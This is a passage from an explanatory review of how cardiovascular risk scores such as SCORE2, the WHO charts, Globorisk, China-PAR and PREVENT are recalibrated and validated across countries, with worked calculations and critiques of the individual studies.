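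Vergouwe and colleagues also simulated new samples in which the original model was correct. Closed testing led to an unnecessary change in 5% to 8% of these samples, close to the intended 5%. In the smallest samples for the prostate model, the average squared error of the weights was 8.0 with automatic re-estimation and 1.0 with closed testing. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that closed testing resulted in fewer updates than fixed schedules when researchers kept a model current over several years.

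Closed testing is less useful when the sample is very large, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. In Austria, every weight differed significantly from the original, but the ranking hardly improved. The procedure also does not test whether to add predictors.

It also helps to decide in advance how large the sample must be. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, suggest using what earlier models imply about the population to simulate samples of different sizes. Researchers can then fit a model to each sample and measure how much worse it performs than a reference model. The method works for updating an existing model as well as for developing a new one.

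A light correction can produce a good calibration curve and still leave some groups with the wrong risk. Suppose a score gives smokers without diabetes and non-smokers with diabetes the same 10% risk, but their true risks are 6% and 14%. If the two groups are equally common, 10% of the people in them have an event and the curve looks perfect. Any correction that uses only the old score will still give both groups the same risk, so separating them requires new weights or a new predictor.

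Ebrahim and colleagues designed a test for errors of this kind and applied it to records of seriously ill patients in American hospitals. They built a model on patients with acute illnesses and used it on patients with chronic ones. It predicted that 40.0% would die in hospital, but 10.4% did. They then corrected the model on a random half of the chronic patients and checked it on the other half. The calibration curve now lay close to the ideal line, but the test still detected different true risks among patients with the same predicted risk. Re-estimating the weights did not remove this error either. With only about 225 deaths to fit the new weights, the researchers could not tell whether the model lacked something important or the weights were imprecise.

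## What can be done where there is no local cohort?

To recalibrate a score in the usual way, researchers need a local cohort with about ten years of follow-up. Most low-income and middle-income countries have none, but they usually have some count of deaths by cause and a survey or two of blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. In aggregate recalibration, researchers keep the weights of an existing score and use averages from these sources to estimate what the level of risk should be.

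### From death rates to a risk chart

SCORE2 Asia-Pacific is a recent example. Hageman and colleagues started from Europe's SCORE2 and grouped the countries of Asia and Oceania by World Health Organization (WHO) estimates of their cardiovascular death rates, adjusted for age and sex. Countries with fewer than 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people are low-risk, those with 100 to 149 are moderate, those with 150 to 299 are high, and those with 300 or more are very high. All the countries in a group share one version of the score.

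SCORE2 predicts non-fatal heart attacks and strokes as well as cardiovascular deaths, but death rates cover only the deaths. The researchers therefore used a multiplier to convert deaths to total events. If a health system records 100 cardiovascular deaths and 400 non-fatal heart attacks and strokes among men in their early fifties, the multiplier for that group is 5. Hageman and colleagues calculated multipliers by age and sex from health records in Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, Brunei and Yinzhou in eastern China, which together covered 8.4 million people and 556,421 events. They added European multipliers to get more stable estimates of how the multiplier changes with age. The multipliers were lower at older ages and in higher-risk regions, presumably because heart attacks and strokes are more often fatal in those groups.

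Multiplying the cardiovascular death rate by the ratio of events to deaths (the multiplier) gives a yearly event rate, from which ten-year risk can be calculated. Suppose that 80 in every 100,000 men aged 50 to 54 die of cardiovascular disease each year, and the multiplier is 5. Then 400 in 100,000, or 0.4%, have an event each year. Suppose the same calculation gives 0.63% for men aged 55 to 59. Ignoring deaths from other causes, a man who has just turned 50 has a 0.996⁵ × 0.9937⁵ = 0.95 chance of having no event in the next ten years, so his risk is about 5%.

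The average risk factors for each age and sex come from the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, a research network that pools health surveys from around the world. The researchers enter these averages into the original score to get its predictions. If the score predicts 7% for the average 50-year-old man and the expected risk, estimated from death rates, is 5%, the score is too high at that age. They repeat this for every five-year age group, then choose the intercept and slope that bring the predictions closest to the expected risks, separately for men and women in each region. This is the correction for level and spread described earlier, fitted to a handful of averages instead of thousands of individual outcomes.

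The slope is less secure. Averages by age show how steeply risk rises as people get older, but not how it differs between smokers and non-smokers of the same age. Yet the slope applies to the whole score. If it is 0.8 because risk rises more slowly with age in some region, the hazard ratio for smoking also shrinks, from 1.7 to 1.7^0.8, or 1.53, whether or not smoking does less harm there.

### How well SCORE2 Asia-Pacific fits

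For a 50-year-old non-smoking man with a systolic blood pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 5.5 mmol/L and HDL cholesterol of 1.3 mmol/L, the recalibrated score gives a ten-year risk of 7% in a low-risk country and 14% in a very-high-risk one. For a woman with the same values, the risks are 3% and 13%. If they smoke, the risks rise to 10% and 22% for the man and 6% and 22% for the woman.

These predictions are generally higher than those the European SCORE2 gives for the same person, even though Hageman and colleagues used the same cut-offs to define the four groups on both continents. A low-risk Asian country therefore can't just use the chart for low-risk Europe.

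The method also assumes that the European weights hold in Asia. The researchers refitted SCORE2 in several Asian cohorts and found hazard ratios very similar to the European ones, though they compared them by eye, without a formal test. In 13 studies from 12 countries, with 9.6 million participants, the score ranked people moderately well, with a pooled C-index of 0.71 and a range of 0.605 to 0.840 across studies.

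There is much less evidence on the level of risk. Hageman and colleagues left most of the 13 studies out of the calibration test because the participants were probably healthier than average or the data were old. They tested calibration on only four sets of records, which they judged close enough to nationally representative. Predicted risk matched observed risk well in Singapore and Thailand, but was too high in South Korea and Brunei. The Brunei data had only seven years of follow-up and many missing values, and the researchers think the short follow-up may have exaggerated the error. They have no such explanation for South Korea, and conclude that countries in the low-risk group still differ enough to need their own recalibration.

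Of the four sets of records, those from Korea, Thailand and Brunei had also helped to set the multipliers, so only the Singaporean test was fully separate. Hageman and colleagues reply that no single data set had much influence on the final predictions, because each region's multipliers combine several sources and the death rates come from every country. They are probably right. The score overestimated Koreans' risk even though Korean records had helped to set the multipliers, which suggests that those records had little influence.

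The calibration test also compared predicted and observed risk by five-year age group, the same groups that the researchers had used for the recalibration. A good match shows that the average prediction at each age is right, but not that 55-year-olds with a predicted risk of 20% have four times as many events as those with 5%. *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* (Neuen, Major and colleagues, 2026) reports generally good calibration for SCORE2 across regions in a much larger collection of cohorts and trials, but it groups Asia with other places, and an average over so many countries can hide errors like those in Korea and Brunei.

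In several high-risk and very-high-risk countries, the researchers found no suitable cohort for testing the score, and the death records they needed for recalibration were often of lower quality. They estimate that 92% of men and 87% of women aged 40 to 69 in the very-high-risk region have a risk above 10%, compared with 38% and 0.8% in the low-risk region. If the death rates or multipliers for the very-high-risk region are too high, a guideline with a 10% threshold could recommend treatment for many people who don't need it.

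### The WHO charts and Globorisk

Two older projects used the same general approach on a larger scale. In *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019) built the WHO charts. In *Laboratory-based and office-based risk scores and charts to predict 10-year risk*, Ueda, Woodward and colleagues (2017) extended Globorisk, which had predicted only deaths, to non-fatal heart attacks and strokes.

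| | SCORE2 Asia-Pacific | WHO charts | Globorisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | 44 cohorts and UK Biobank, mostly European | 85 cohorts, with nearly nine in ten participants in Europe or North America | Eight cohorts from the United States and Puerto Rico |
| Target populations | Four groups of countries with similar death rates | 21 world regions | 182 countries |
| Source of event rates | WHO death rates, times multipliers | Global Burden of Disease estimates of new heart attacks and strokes | WHO death rates, divided by case-fatality rates |
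| Outcome | One, cardiovascular disease | CHD and stroke, recalibrated separately | One, cardiovascular disease |
| Tests of the level of risk | South Korea, Singapore, Thailand, Brunei | New Zealand | Iran, Scotland, Australia |

Kaptoge and colleagues recalibrated CHD and stroke separately, so the weight of each risk factor depends on a region's mix of the two diseases. In their data, an extra 1 mmol/L of cholesterol multiplied men's hazard of CHD by 1.26 but their hazard of stroke by only 1.03, while high blood pressure mattered more for stroke. SCORE2 Asia-Pacific uses a single cholesterol weight for both diseases. This difference had almost no effect on how well the two scores ranked people by risk, as their C-indices differed by 0.003 in Hageman's comparison.

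The WHO charts take their event rates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates disease rates for every country, often by statistical modelling because local data are missing. A 60-year-old male smoker with a systolic pressure of 140, cholesterol of 5 mmol/L and no diabetes has a predicted risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia. Kaptoge and colleagues found that the predictions agreed with the Global Burden of Disease estimates, but they had recalibrated the charts to those same estimates, so the agreement shows only that the arithmetic was right. Their one test against a nationally representative cohort, over five years, went well, but it was in New Zealand, a rich country that has its own score and little need of the WHO charts.

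Kaptoge and colleagues also point out two sources of error in using population figures. The figures include second and third heart attacks, which makes the risk of a first event look too high. They also include people on preventive drugs, which makes the risk without treatment look too low. The team lacked the data to say how large either error is. Both would affect any score recalibrated from national statistics.

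For Globorisk, Ueda and colleagues divided each country's death rates by its case-fatality rate, the share of people who die within a year of a heart attack or stroke. Dividing by a case-fatality rate of 20% is the same as multiplying by 5. Published case-fatality rates existed for regions of the world but were not broken down by age, so the researchers took the age pattern from Swedish registries that contained more than a million events. The results were close to the event rates recorded by registries in several high-income countries. Elsewhere, an error in the case-fatality rate leads directly to an error in the predictions. For example, 300 deaths imply 750 events if the case-fatality rate is 40%, but 1,000 if it is 30%.

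Globorisk's estimates for China show how much depends on these inputs. A 65-year-old non-smoking man with diabetes, a systolic pressure of 160 and cholesterol of 6 mmol/L has a predicted risk of 21% in Japan and the United States and 53% in China. The Framingham equation overestimated Chinese men's risk several times over in the cohorts described earlier, yet Globorisk puts this man's risk in China at two and a half times his risk in the United States. Part of the reversal must come from stroke, which the older CHD equation left out, and from the fall in American death rates since Framingham. Without Chinese cohorts, it is hard to say how much comes from errors in the death and case-fatality rates.

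Clinics in countries with no cohort often have no laboratory either, so both projects published a second version that uses body mass index in place of cholesterol and diabetes. Of the people the full WHO chart rated above 20%, the simpler chart put only about 65% of the men and 35% of the women in the same category, and most of those it missed had diabetes. But it rated more than 97% of the whole group above 10%, so a clinic could use it to decide whom to send for a blood test. Ueda and colleagues calculated that in low-income and middle-income countries, 11% to 50% of people would need the test to find 95% of those at high risk.

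The different methods can produce very different risk estimates for the same people. *Comparison of laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based WHO and GLOBORISK CVD risk scores* applied both scores to 2,465 adults aged 40 to 74 from villages and small towns near Hyderabad, in southern India. The median risk for men was 6% on the WHO chart for South Asia and 12% on the Indian version of Globorisk. For women, the medians were 3% and 5%. About a quarter of the men had a risk of 10% or more on the WHO chart, compared with 70% on Globorisk. The comparison can't show which estimates are closer to the true risk, though the small Rishi Valley study favoured Globorisk.

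Risk scores also give different results outside India. *Regional variations in cardiovascular risk predictions* applied three scores to 86,430 people in 53 national surveys, and the average ten-year risk was 3.7% on SCORE2, 7.8% on the WHO charts and 12.4% on Framingham. Some of the gap arises because the scores count different events.

### One region, two sets of death rates

In *Recalibration of a Framingham risk equation for a rural population in India* (2009), Chow, Joshi and colleagues tested how much the choice of death rates matters. They calculated the average ten-year risk of CHD among adults over 30 in rural Andhra Pradesh with the original Framingham equation, with a version recalibrated using local risk factors and local death records, and with a version recalibrated using the same risk factors and India's national death rates.

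| Version | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original Framingham | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| Recalibrated with local death records | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Recalibrated with national death rates | 18.9% | 8.2% |

The two recalibrated versions use the same weights and risk factors for the same people. They differ only in the death rates, and using the national rates nearly doubled the predicted risk. Chow and colleagues concluded that equations recalibrated with national figures are unlikely to suit every region of India.

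If the local records are right, the Framingham equation was already accurate for the men, by coincidence, and recalibrating it with national data would have made it much worse. But the local records may be wrong. A few villages have far fewer deaths than a country, and the cause of a death at home is hard to establish, so some of the gap between the local and national figures could come from the quality of the two sources. The researchers had no data on later heart attacks to settle the matter. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about charts that cover whole countries or groups of countries. In SCORE2 Asia-Pacific, two countries with 155 and 295 deaths per 100,000 get the same chart, and so do all the districts within each of them. Hageman and colleagues say that the method could work for areas as small as a neighbourhood if someone collects good data there.

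### A recalibration with nothing to check it against

In *Recalibration of Framingham risk for a local population of Sri Lanka*, Ranasinghe, Ekanayake and colleagues (2024) adapted the Framingham score to the Kurunegala district using the figures available locally. They examined 1,102 people aged 30 to 59 in 2019 and 2020, kept the Framingham weights and replaced the average risk factors with those of their participants. To estimate baseline survival for men, they divided the district's 9,835 cardiovascular events among men in 2019 by its 838,351 male residents. This gives a rate of about 1.2% a year, or an 88.8% chance of going ten years without an event. For women the chance was 91.6%.

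Average predicted risk fell from 11.8% to 8.1%, and the share of people with a predicted risk above 20% fell from 17.0% to 10.9%. Ranasinghe and colleagues concluded that the original equation overestimates risk, and that a local version would save money by avoiding unnecessary treatment.

The arithmetic doesn't support that much confidence. The researchers applied the 1.2% rate, which covers males of all ages, to people between 30 and 59. Children lower the rate and the elderly raise it, so the error could go either way. The researchers also used the whole population's event-free share as the baseline survival of an average person, which overstates everyone's hazard for the reason given earlier.

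Among people in their thirties, the reported number above 20% rose from 2 to 7, which should also be impossible. Replacing baseline survival and the averages multiplies every man's hazard by one constant and every woman's by another. The number of people above 20% fell overall among both men and women, so both constants must be below 1, and the number could not have risen in any age group. Either the two calculations used different weights or one of them contains a mistake.

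Sri Lanka does have a cohort that could serve as a rough check. *Validation of the World Health Organization/International Society of Hypertension (WHO/ISH) cardiovascular risk* (Thulani, Mettananda and colleagues, 2021) reports 215 events (8.5%) among 2,517 people followed from 2007 to 2017 in Ragama, a more urban area near Colombo. *Development and validation of a cardiovascular risk prediction model for Sri Lankans* (Mettananda, Sanjeewa and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly narrower definition of an event and reports 179 (6.9%) among 2,596 people from the same cohort.

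The Ragama participants were on average about seven years older than those in Kurunegala. In the 1998 Framingham equation for men, being seven years older multiplies the hazard by about 1.4, so people in Ragama of the same age as the Kurunegala group would have had a risk of roughly 6%. This suggests that even the recalibrated average of 8.1% may be too high. But the two places differ, and the Framingham score used in Kurunegala may cover more kinds of event, such as heart failure. Ranasinghe and colleagues plan to contact their participants again after ten years, so predicted and observed risk in Kurunegala cannot be compared directly until about 2030.

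## Did recalibrated scores hold up, and did locally built ones do better?

A recalibrated score nearly always fits the people whose data were used to recalibrate it, so a harder test is whether it fits other people. Li and colleagues checked their recalibrated scores on Kailuan participants they had held back, but these came from the same community as the rest. Researchers in Singapore went further and used a second cohort.

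### Two cohorts in Singapore

*Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* recalibrated the Pooled Cohort Equations for white Americans on 6,900 Singaporeans, separately for men and women of Chinese, Malay and Indian origin. It then tested them on 8,385 people from another cohort recruited at almost the same time. National registries supplied the heart attacks, strokes and deaths in both cohorts, so few events can have been missed. The ratios below are predicted-to-observed.

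| Group | Ratio, recalibration cohort | Ratio, second cohort | Observed events, second cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 1.01 | 1.30 | 125 |
| Chinese women | 1.02 | 1.49 | 50 |
| Malay men | 0.93 | 1.03 | 233 |
| Malay women | 0.92 | 0.74 | 151 |
| Indian men | 0.94 | 0.97 | 208 |
| Indian women | 0.93 | 1.05 | 110 |
| Everyone | 0.96 | 1.03 | 880 |

In the recalibration cohort, no group's ratio was off by more than 8%. In the second cohort, the overall ratio was almost perfect, but only because the overestimate in Chinese participants offset the underestimate in Malay women. The ratio for Chinese women is based on 50 events, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.2. Even so, the recalibrated equations did better in the second cohort than the original ones, which overestimated risk in Chinese and Malay participants.

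The researchers suggest that the two cohorts were too different. People in the second joined at an average age of 58, compared with 45 in the first, and more of them had diabetes and high blood pressure. But the equations already include age, diabetes and blood pressure, so these differences should cause errors only if the weights are wrong for some Singaporeans. The calibration slope for Chinese men also suggests a problem with the weights. It was 0.94 in the first cohort and 1.45 in the second, where the predictions were too close together.

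SCORE2 Asia-Pacific, which has one version for all low-risk countries, did worse than the local recalibrations. Among Chinese participants in both cohorts, it predicted more than twice the observed risk for the 60% with the lowest predictions. Among Malays, it overestimated risk for people at low risk and underestimated it for people at high risk. It fitted Indians reasonably well. Hageman and colleagues had reported a good match for Singapore as a whole, but gave no separate results for its ethnic groups.

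The comparison slightly favours the local versions, because they were recalibrated with data from one of the two cohorts. The scores also differ in the outcomes they predict and the people they cover. Singapore's Framingham score predicts only CHD and, like SCORE2 Asia-Pacific, leaves out people with diabetes.

### Recalibrated Framingham scores in mainland China

Tests of the Framingham score in mainland China gave contradictory results. Recalibration worked well in a 2004 study by Liu and colleagues, who tested the recalibrated score on the same people whose averages they had used to recalibrate it. It also worked well in the six Chinese cohorts of the Asia Pacific Cohort Studies Collaboration.

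*Estimation of 10-year risk of fatal and nonfatal ischemic cardiovascular diseases* (2006) reports a much worse result. In 17,329 people from a multicentre Chinese cohort, recalibrated Framingham models overestimated CHD risk by about 97% in men and 228% in women (predicted-to-observed ratios of about 2.0 and 3.3).

The most likely reason is that the baseline did not suit these people. If it had come from the 17,329 participants themselves, the average prediction would almost automatically have been close to the observed risk, so it probably came from other people or counted different events. The researchers built their own score on a second Chinese cohort, which had only 105 coronary events among 9,903 people in 17 years. If they took the baseline from that cohort, chance could explain part of the error, especially in women, who have fewer coronary events than men.

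Liu's result is compatible with this one, because a recalibrated score can fit the people whose averages were used to recalibrate it and still be badly miscalibrated for others in the same country.

The 2006 researchers designed their own score to predict heart attacks and ischaemic strokes together, because the cohort they built it on had 266 strokes, two and a half times the number of coronary events. When they tested it on the same 17,329 people, it ranked them well by risk (a C-index of about 0.79 in both sexes), and predicted risk agreed satisfactorily with observed risk.

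### Ten regions, ten corrections

The China Kadoorie Biobank, a cohort of half a million adults from five urban and five rural areas, shows how much the right baseline varies within China. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) used it in *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China* to test the WHO chart that needs no blood tests. They followed 412,225 people aged 40 to 79 for a median of 11 years and lost track of fewer than 1%. Ten-year stroke risk was above 30% in one urban area, Nangang, and below 10% in another, Wuzhong. The WHO chart for East Asia gives similar people the same prediction in both places, and it underestimated risk in eight of the ten regions.

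The researchers then recalibrated the model separately in each region. The overall predicted-to-observed ratio went from 0.189 to 1.027 in women and from 0.543 to 1.089 in men.

The two "before" figures come from the original WHO model, before the WHO adjusted it for East Asian disease rates, according to the accepted manuscript of *Validation of the World Health Organization non-laboratory-based cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2022). They therefore do not measure the error of the chart that Chinese doctors would use.

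The ratios also depend on how stroke is defined. They use a definition that covers every kind of disease of the brain's blood vessels, and 40,171 women had such an event, compared with 3,835 who had a heart attack or died of CHD. Under the narrower definition that the biobank's researchers chose for their own score, 27,222 women had a stroke. An earlier test of the East Asian chart, on 29,337 people from 16 provinces, counted fewer kinds of event and found the chart overestimated risk. Yang and colleagues think the difference in definitions partly explains the conflicting results.

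Recalibration also improved the ranking of the whole cohort. The C-index for women rose from 0.674 to 0.749, but it hardly changed within each region. Applying the same correction to everyone could not have improved the ranking, but recalibrating by region has the same effect as adding region to the equation, so a woman in Nangang now ranks above a similar woman in Wuzhong.

The ratios near 1 are weak evidence that the corrections would hold for anyone else, because the researchers recalibrated and tested on the same people. The study had more than 75,000 events, so chance is not the problem, but it is unknown whether each correction would fit residents who did not volunteer, or the same region ten years later. Yang and colleagues say that each regional version is a new model and needs external validation. The recalibrated versions still slightly underestimated risk in people with diabetes,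 which this WHO chart leaves out.

They also concede that repeating the exercise for every area as small as these is not feasible, and suggest starting with provinces.

### China-PAR's record

China-PAR is a locally built risk score. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Cardiovascular Disease Prediction Models*, China-PAR's developers built it using data from 21,320 adults, who had 1,048 events over an average of 12.3 years. They then tested it in two other Chinese cohorts, and the 2019 Chinese guidelines adopted it.

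The table gives its predicted-to-observed ratios. Li and colleagues measured the Kailuan ratios and cite those for the developers' test, Fangshan and Yinzhou. The Xinjiang figures come from *External validation of three atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk equations* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), a study of 3,347 Uyghur and Kazakh villagers in China's far north-west.

| Cohort | Period | Men | Women |
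|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' larger test cohort | 5 years | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Fangshan, rural Beijing | 5 years | Not given | 1.29 |
| Yinzhou, eastern China | 5 years | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Xinjiang villages | 5 years | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Kailuan, northern China | 10 years | 1.22 | 1.93 |

China-PAR predicted nearly twice the observed risk for women in Kailuan and little more than half of it in Yinzhou. Some of the gap comes from how researchers counted events. China-PAR predicts all types of stroke, but Li and colleagues counted only ischaemic ones, which makes the score look too high in Kailuan. The Yinzhou researchers relied on electronic health records, which may include mild or suspected cases that a research cohort would reject, and this would make the score look too low.

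Real differences in risk probably matter more. Women in the Kailuan and Xinjiang cohorts had almost the same average age, 52 to 53, but 8.4% of those in Xinjiang had an event within five years, compared with 2.8% within ten years in Kailuan. Counting haemorrhagic strokes in only one cohort can't account for a difference that large. China-PAR adjusts for region and for urban or rural residence, but evidently not enough.

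The good result for men in Xinjiang may be partly luck. China-PAR was built to predict ten-year risk, so Jiang and colleagues needed a five-year baseline survival, which they calculated from the average five-year event rate in China-PAR's source cohorts. This gives the share of the whole population that stayed event-free, which is lower than the survival of a person with average risk factors, so it inflates everyone's prediction. With a proper baseline, China-PAR would probably have underestimated men's risk too.

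China-PAR's predictions were closer to the observed risk than those of the American Pooled Cohort Equations for men in Yinzhou, Xinjiang and Kailuan, but for women only in Xinjiang. In Xinjiang, the American equations predicted 30% of the observed risk in women and 51% in men. The two scores ranked people about equally well in Xinjiang and Kailuan. China-PAR therefore had some advantage over the uncorrected American equations, but it needed local recalibration nearly as much.

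Recalibration did not always work in these cohorts either. In Yinzhou it greatly improved the overall fit but left errors among people at highest risk. In Xinjiang, Jiang and colleagues replaced China-PAR's baseline and average risk factors with local ones, and the fit for women got worse. The statistic measuring the gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 13.5 to 26.2, because the new version overestimated risk for the women at highest risk. In Fangshan, the recalibrated Pooled Cohort Equations still underestimated risk by more than 80% in both sexes. A baseline taken correctly from the same cohort should have removed most of the average error, so this result suggests a mistake in how the recalibration was done more than a limit of the method.

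*Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea* argues that countries with local data should use them to build and validate scores, because the mix of heart disease and stroke varies and the weights may vary with it. But it also points out that most of the Chinese cohorts collected their first data in the 1990s, and that risk factors have changed since. Many local scores have never been tested externally. Most Korean models have only been validated internally, often on people from health-screening centres, which is one reason Korean guidelines give them a minor role. In Japan, guideline writers chose the Suita score from ten Japanese candidates based on its internal validation. They tried to arrange an external test, but cardiovascular risk differs so much between urban and other areas that they could not agree on a standard population.

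### A Korean score in China

*K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a Korean score, K-CVD, with the American Pooled Cohort Equations and China-PAR in 9,532 Chinese adults aged 45 to 79 from a national survey. K-CVD comes from the records of 398,585 members of Korea's national health insurance system and includes kidney function and physical activity. After nine years, its predicted-to-observed ratio was 0.97, against 1.17 for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.90 for China-PAR. All three had a C-index of about 0.78.

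There are two reasons to doubt the main result. The cohort had only 114 events, so the observed risk has a margin of error of almost 20%, about the same as the gap between the best and worst scores. All three scores also had calibration slopes below 0.6, so K-CVD's predictions were much too extreme even though its average prediction was good.

The number of events is suspiciously low. Only 1.2% of participants had one, compared with 5.6% over ten years in Kailuan, where people were younger on average. Of the 114 events, 14 were non-fatal strokes, in a country where strokes far outnumber heart attacks. Zhang and colleagues took the heart attacks and strokes from the survey's exit module, a questionnaire that interviewers normally give to the family of a participant who has died, so it would miss most people who survived a heart attack or stroke.

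The predictions look too low as well. The paper reports an average risk of 1.40% on the Pooled Cohort Equations. The baseline survival it quotes for those equations implies a ten-year risk of 8.6% for the average man in the American source cohorts and 3.4% for the average woman, and the median in Kailuan was 5.5%. A cohort with an average age near 60 should have had a much higher average risk. If both the events and the predictions are too low, a ratio near 1 is a coincidence. The paper's advice that Chinese doctors adopt treatment thresholds of 1% to 2% depends on the same event rate.

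### PREVENT in Emirati adults

Few people in the cohorts behind these scores came from the Arab world. *External validation of the American heart association's PREVENT equations* (Al-Shamsi and Govender, 2025) tested PREVENT on 897 Emiratis aged 30 to 79 who attended one hospital in 2008 and were followed for about ten years. The C-index was 0.81 to 0.82 in women and 0.70 to 0.72 in men, depending on whether the equation included a measure of long-term blood sugar.

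PREVENT overestimated risk in people with low predictions and underestimated it in people with high ones, especially among men. Its predictions were therefore too close together, whereas in Kailuan they were too spread out, with slopes below 1. Al-Shamsi and Govender conclude that PREVENT works well for Emirati women and needs recalibration to be more accurate.

The conclusion about women is based on very few events, roughly 37 (8.2% of women), compared with about 60 among men (13.4%). The ranking of women by risk looks good, but 37 events are too few to show whether the predicted risks are accurate from low to high. Hospital patients may also be less healthy than other Emiratis, which would raise the observed risk.

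### When the test cohort is unusually healthy

UK Biobank recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and has recorded plenty of cardiovascular events, but its participants are volunteers and on the whole healthier than other Britons. *Independent external validation of the QRISK3 cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* (2023) followed 403,370 of them who had no cardiovascular disease and took no statins, and 22,323 had an event. QRISK3 overpredicted risk by as much as 20%, mostly in older people. It had underestimated risk when its developers tested it on general-practice records.

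An accurate score can look wrong in a cohort of volunteers. Suppose QRISK3 correctly predicts a 10% risk for ordinary patients with a given age, blood pressure and other risk factors. Volunteers with the same values may also exercise more, eat better and see a doctor sooner. If all this lowers their hazard by a fifth, their risk is 1 − 0.90^0.8, or 8.1%, and the predicted-to-observed ratio in the cohort is about 1.24. Recalibrating the score to the volunteers would give ordinary patients a predicted risk of 8.1% when their true risk is 10%.

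Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, applied PREVENT, SCORE2 and QRISK3 to 302,670 UK Biobank participants. The scores overestimated risk in most comparisons. The researchers attribute this partly to healthy volunteers and partly to the data behind PREVENT and QRISK3, which came largely or wholly from health records. Such records over-represent people with more health problems because they see doctors more often. As evidence, the researchers note that 2.7% of UK Biobank participants had an event, against 4.4% in SCORE2's source cohorts over a similar period. That comparison does not adjust for age or other risk factors, so it is only suggestive. QRISK3 treats deaths from other causes as dropouts, which would also produce an overestimate, mainly among older people.

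The choice of events made a larger difference than the choice of score. Among the same women, 1.55% had an event by SCORE2's definition, 1.85% by PREVENT's and 4.24% by QRISK3's. PREVENT overestimated risk by its own definition, and its predictions came closest to the observed risk under QRISK3's, which includes events PREVENT was not built to predict. QRISK3's broader definition probably offset the overestimation. If so, this weakens Kastrati and colleagues' view that the scores' similar performance across definitions is a sign that they transfer well.

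Their calibration slopes (0.10 to 0.68) are not comparable with those in other studies because they come from a straight line fitted to the average risks of groups of people. For QRISK3 in women, that line puts the observed risk at 7% or more at every level of predicted risk, although only 4.24% of the women had an event. The fit probably gave small groups with very high predictions as much influence as large ones.

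### What a convincing test needs

A recalibrated score has to be tested on people whose data were not used to recalibrate it, preferably from another place or a later period. The same applies to the original score and the data used to build it. UK Biobank supplied some of SCORE2's source data, so Kastrati and colleagues repeated their analysis with weights estimated without UK Biobank data, and got similar results.

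The cohort also needs enough people in each group that matters. If a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 events, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest, a group with a ten-year risk of 5% needs about 4,000 people. A group with a risk of 2.8%, like the women in Kailuan, would need more than 7,000. Estimating calibration separately for men and women in three ethnic groups may therefore take 25,000 people or more. Pooling the groups requires fewer people but can hide differences between them. In Singapore, the pooled ratio was 1.03, while the separate ratios were 0.74 and 1.49.

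Follow-up should last as long as the period the score predicts. When it stops at five years, researchers need a five-year baseline, and if the score's developers haven't published one, they have to estimate it. For the 2008 Framingham score, Jiang and colleagues halved the ten-year event rate, although people have more events in the second five years than in the first because they are older.

Researchers should also count the events the score was built to predict, and find nearly all of them. Kastrati and colleagues assessed the studies behind the three scores with PROBAST, a standard checklist for bias in prediction research, and rated all three at high risk. One reason was that 12 of the 45 data sets behind SCORE2 did not include non-fatal events, so a person there who survived a heart attack was counted as not having had one.

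Finally, the participants should resemble the patients whom doctors will assess. Singapore's second cohort comes closer to this than the others, because its investigators drew an age-stratified random sample of residents aged 40 to 80 from 15 districts. National registries recorded the participants' events for about ten years. But the cohort is small, with only 50 events among Chinese women, the group in which the recalibrated equations were furthest from the observed risk.

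## Should a score take account of race or ethnicity?

QRISK3 predicts a higher risk for an Indian patient than for an otherwise identical white patient, while SCORE2 predicts the same risk for both. In the United States, the Pooled Cohort Equations had separate versions for Black and white adults, but PREVENT, which has replaced them, does not use race.

### Two American designs

The Pooled Cohort Equations are four equations, one for each combination of sex and race. *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers used data on 11,240 white women, 9,098 white men, 2,641 Black women and 1,647 Black men. They wanted the equations to reflect the higher rates of heart disease and stroke among Black Americans. There was no version for Asian or Hispanic Americans.

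PREVENT has separate equations for women and men but not for racial or ethnic groups. Doctors can add two laboratory tests and a social deprivation index, which measures how disadvantaged the patient's zip code area is. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that 13% of the people in the developers' data were Black, 5% were Hispanic and 3% were Asian.

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, published in March, adopted PREVENT for decisions about cholesterol treatment. PREVENT's estimates are 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations, so the guideline also lowered the treatment thresholds. Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that doctors should now recommend treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and can reasonably offer it from 3%.

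### What an ethnic term can and cannot do

A factor in a risk score has to improve the prediction, but it does not have to cause disease. Ethnicity can improve the prediction if it is associated with causes the score does not measure. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the source population and has 1.3 times the hazard of other people with the same risk factors. An equation without ethnicity fits the average hazard, which is 1.03 times the majority's. If the majority's true risk is 10%, the equation predicts 10.3% for everyone. The true risk in the smaller group is 12.8%, so the equation underestimates their risk by 2.5 percentage points, while it overestimates the majority's by only 0.3.

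Members of the team that developed PREVENT write in *Race, racism and risk prediction for cardiovascular disease* (Medical Xpress, 2024) that they worried about underpredicting risk in a group that heart disease affects disproportionately. Khan and colleagues add that doctors already prescribe statins too rarely to some disadvantaged groups.

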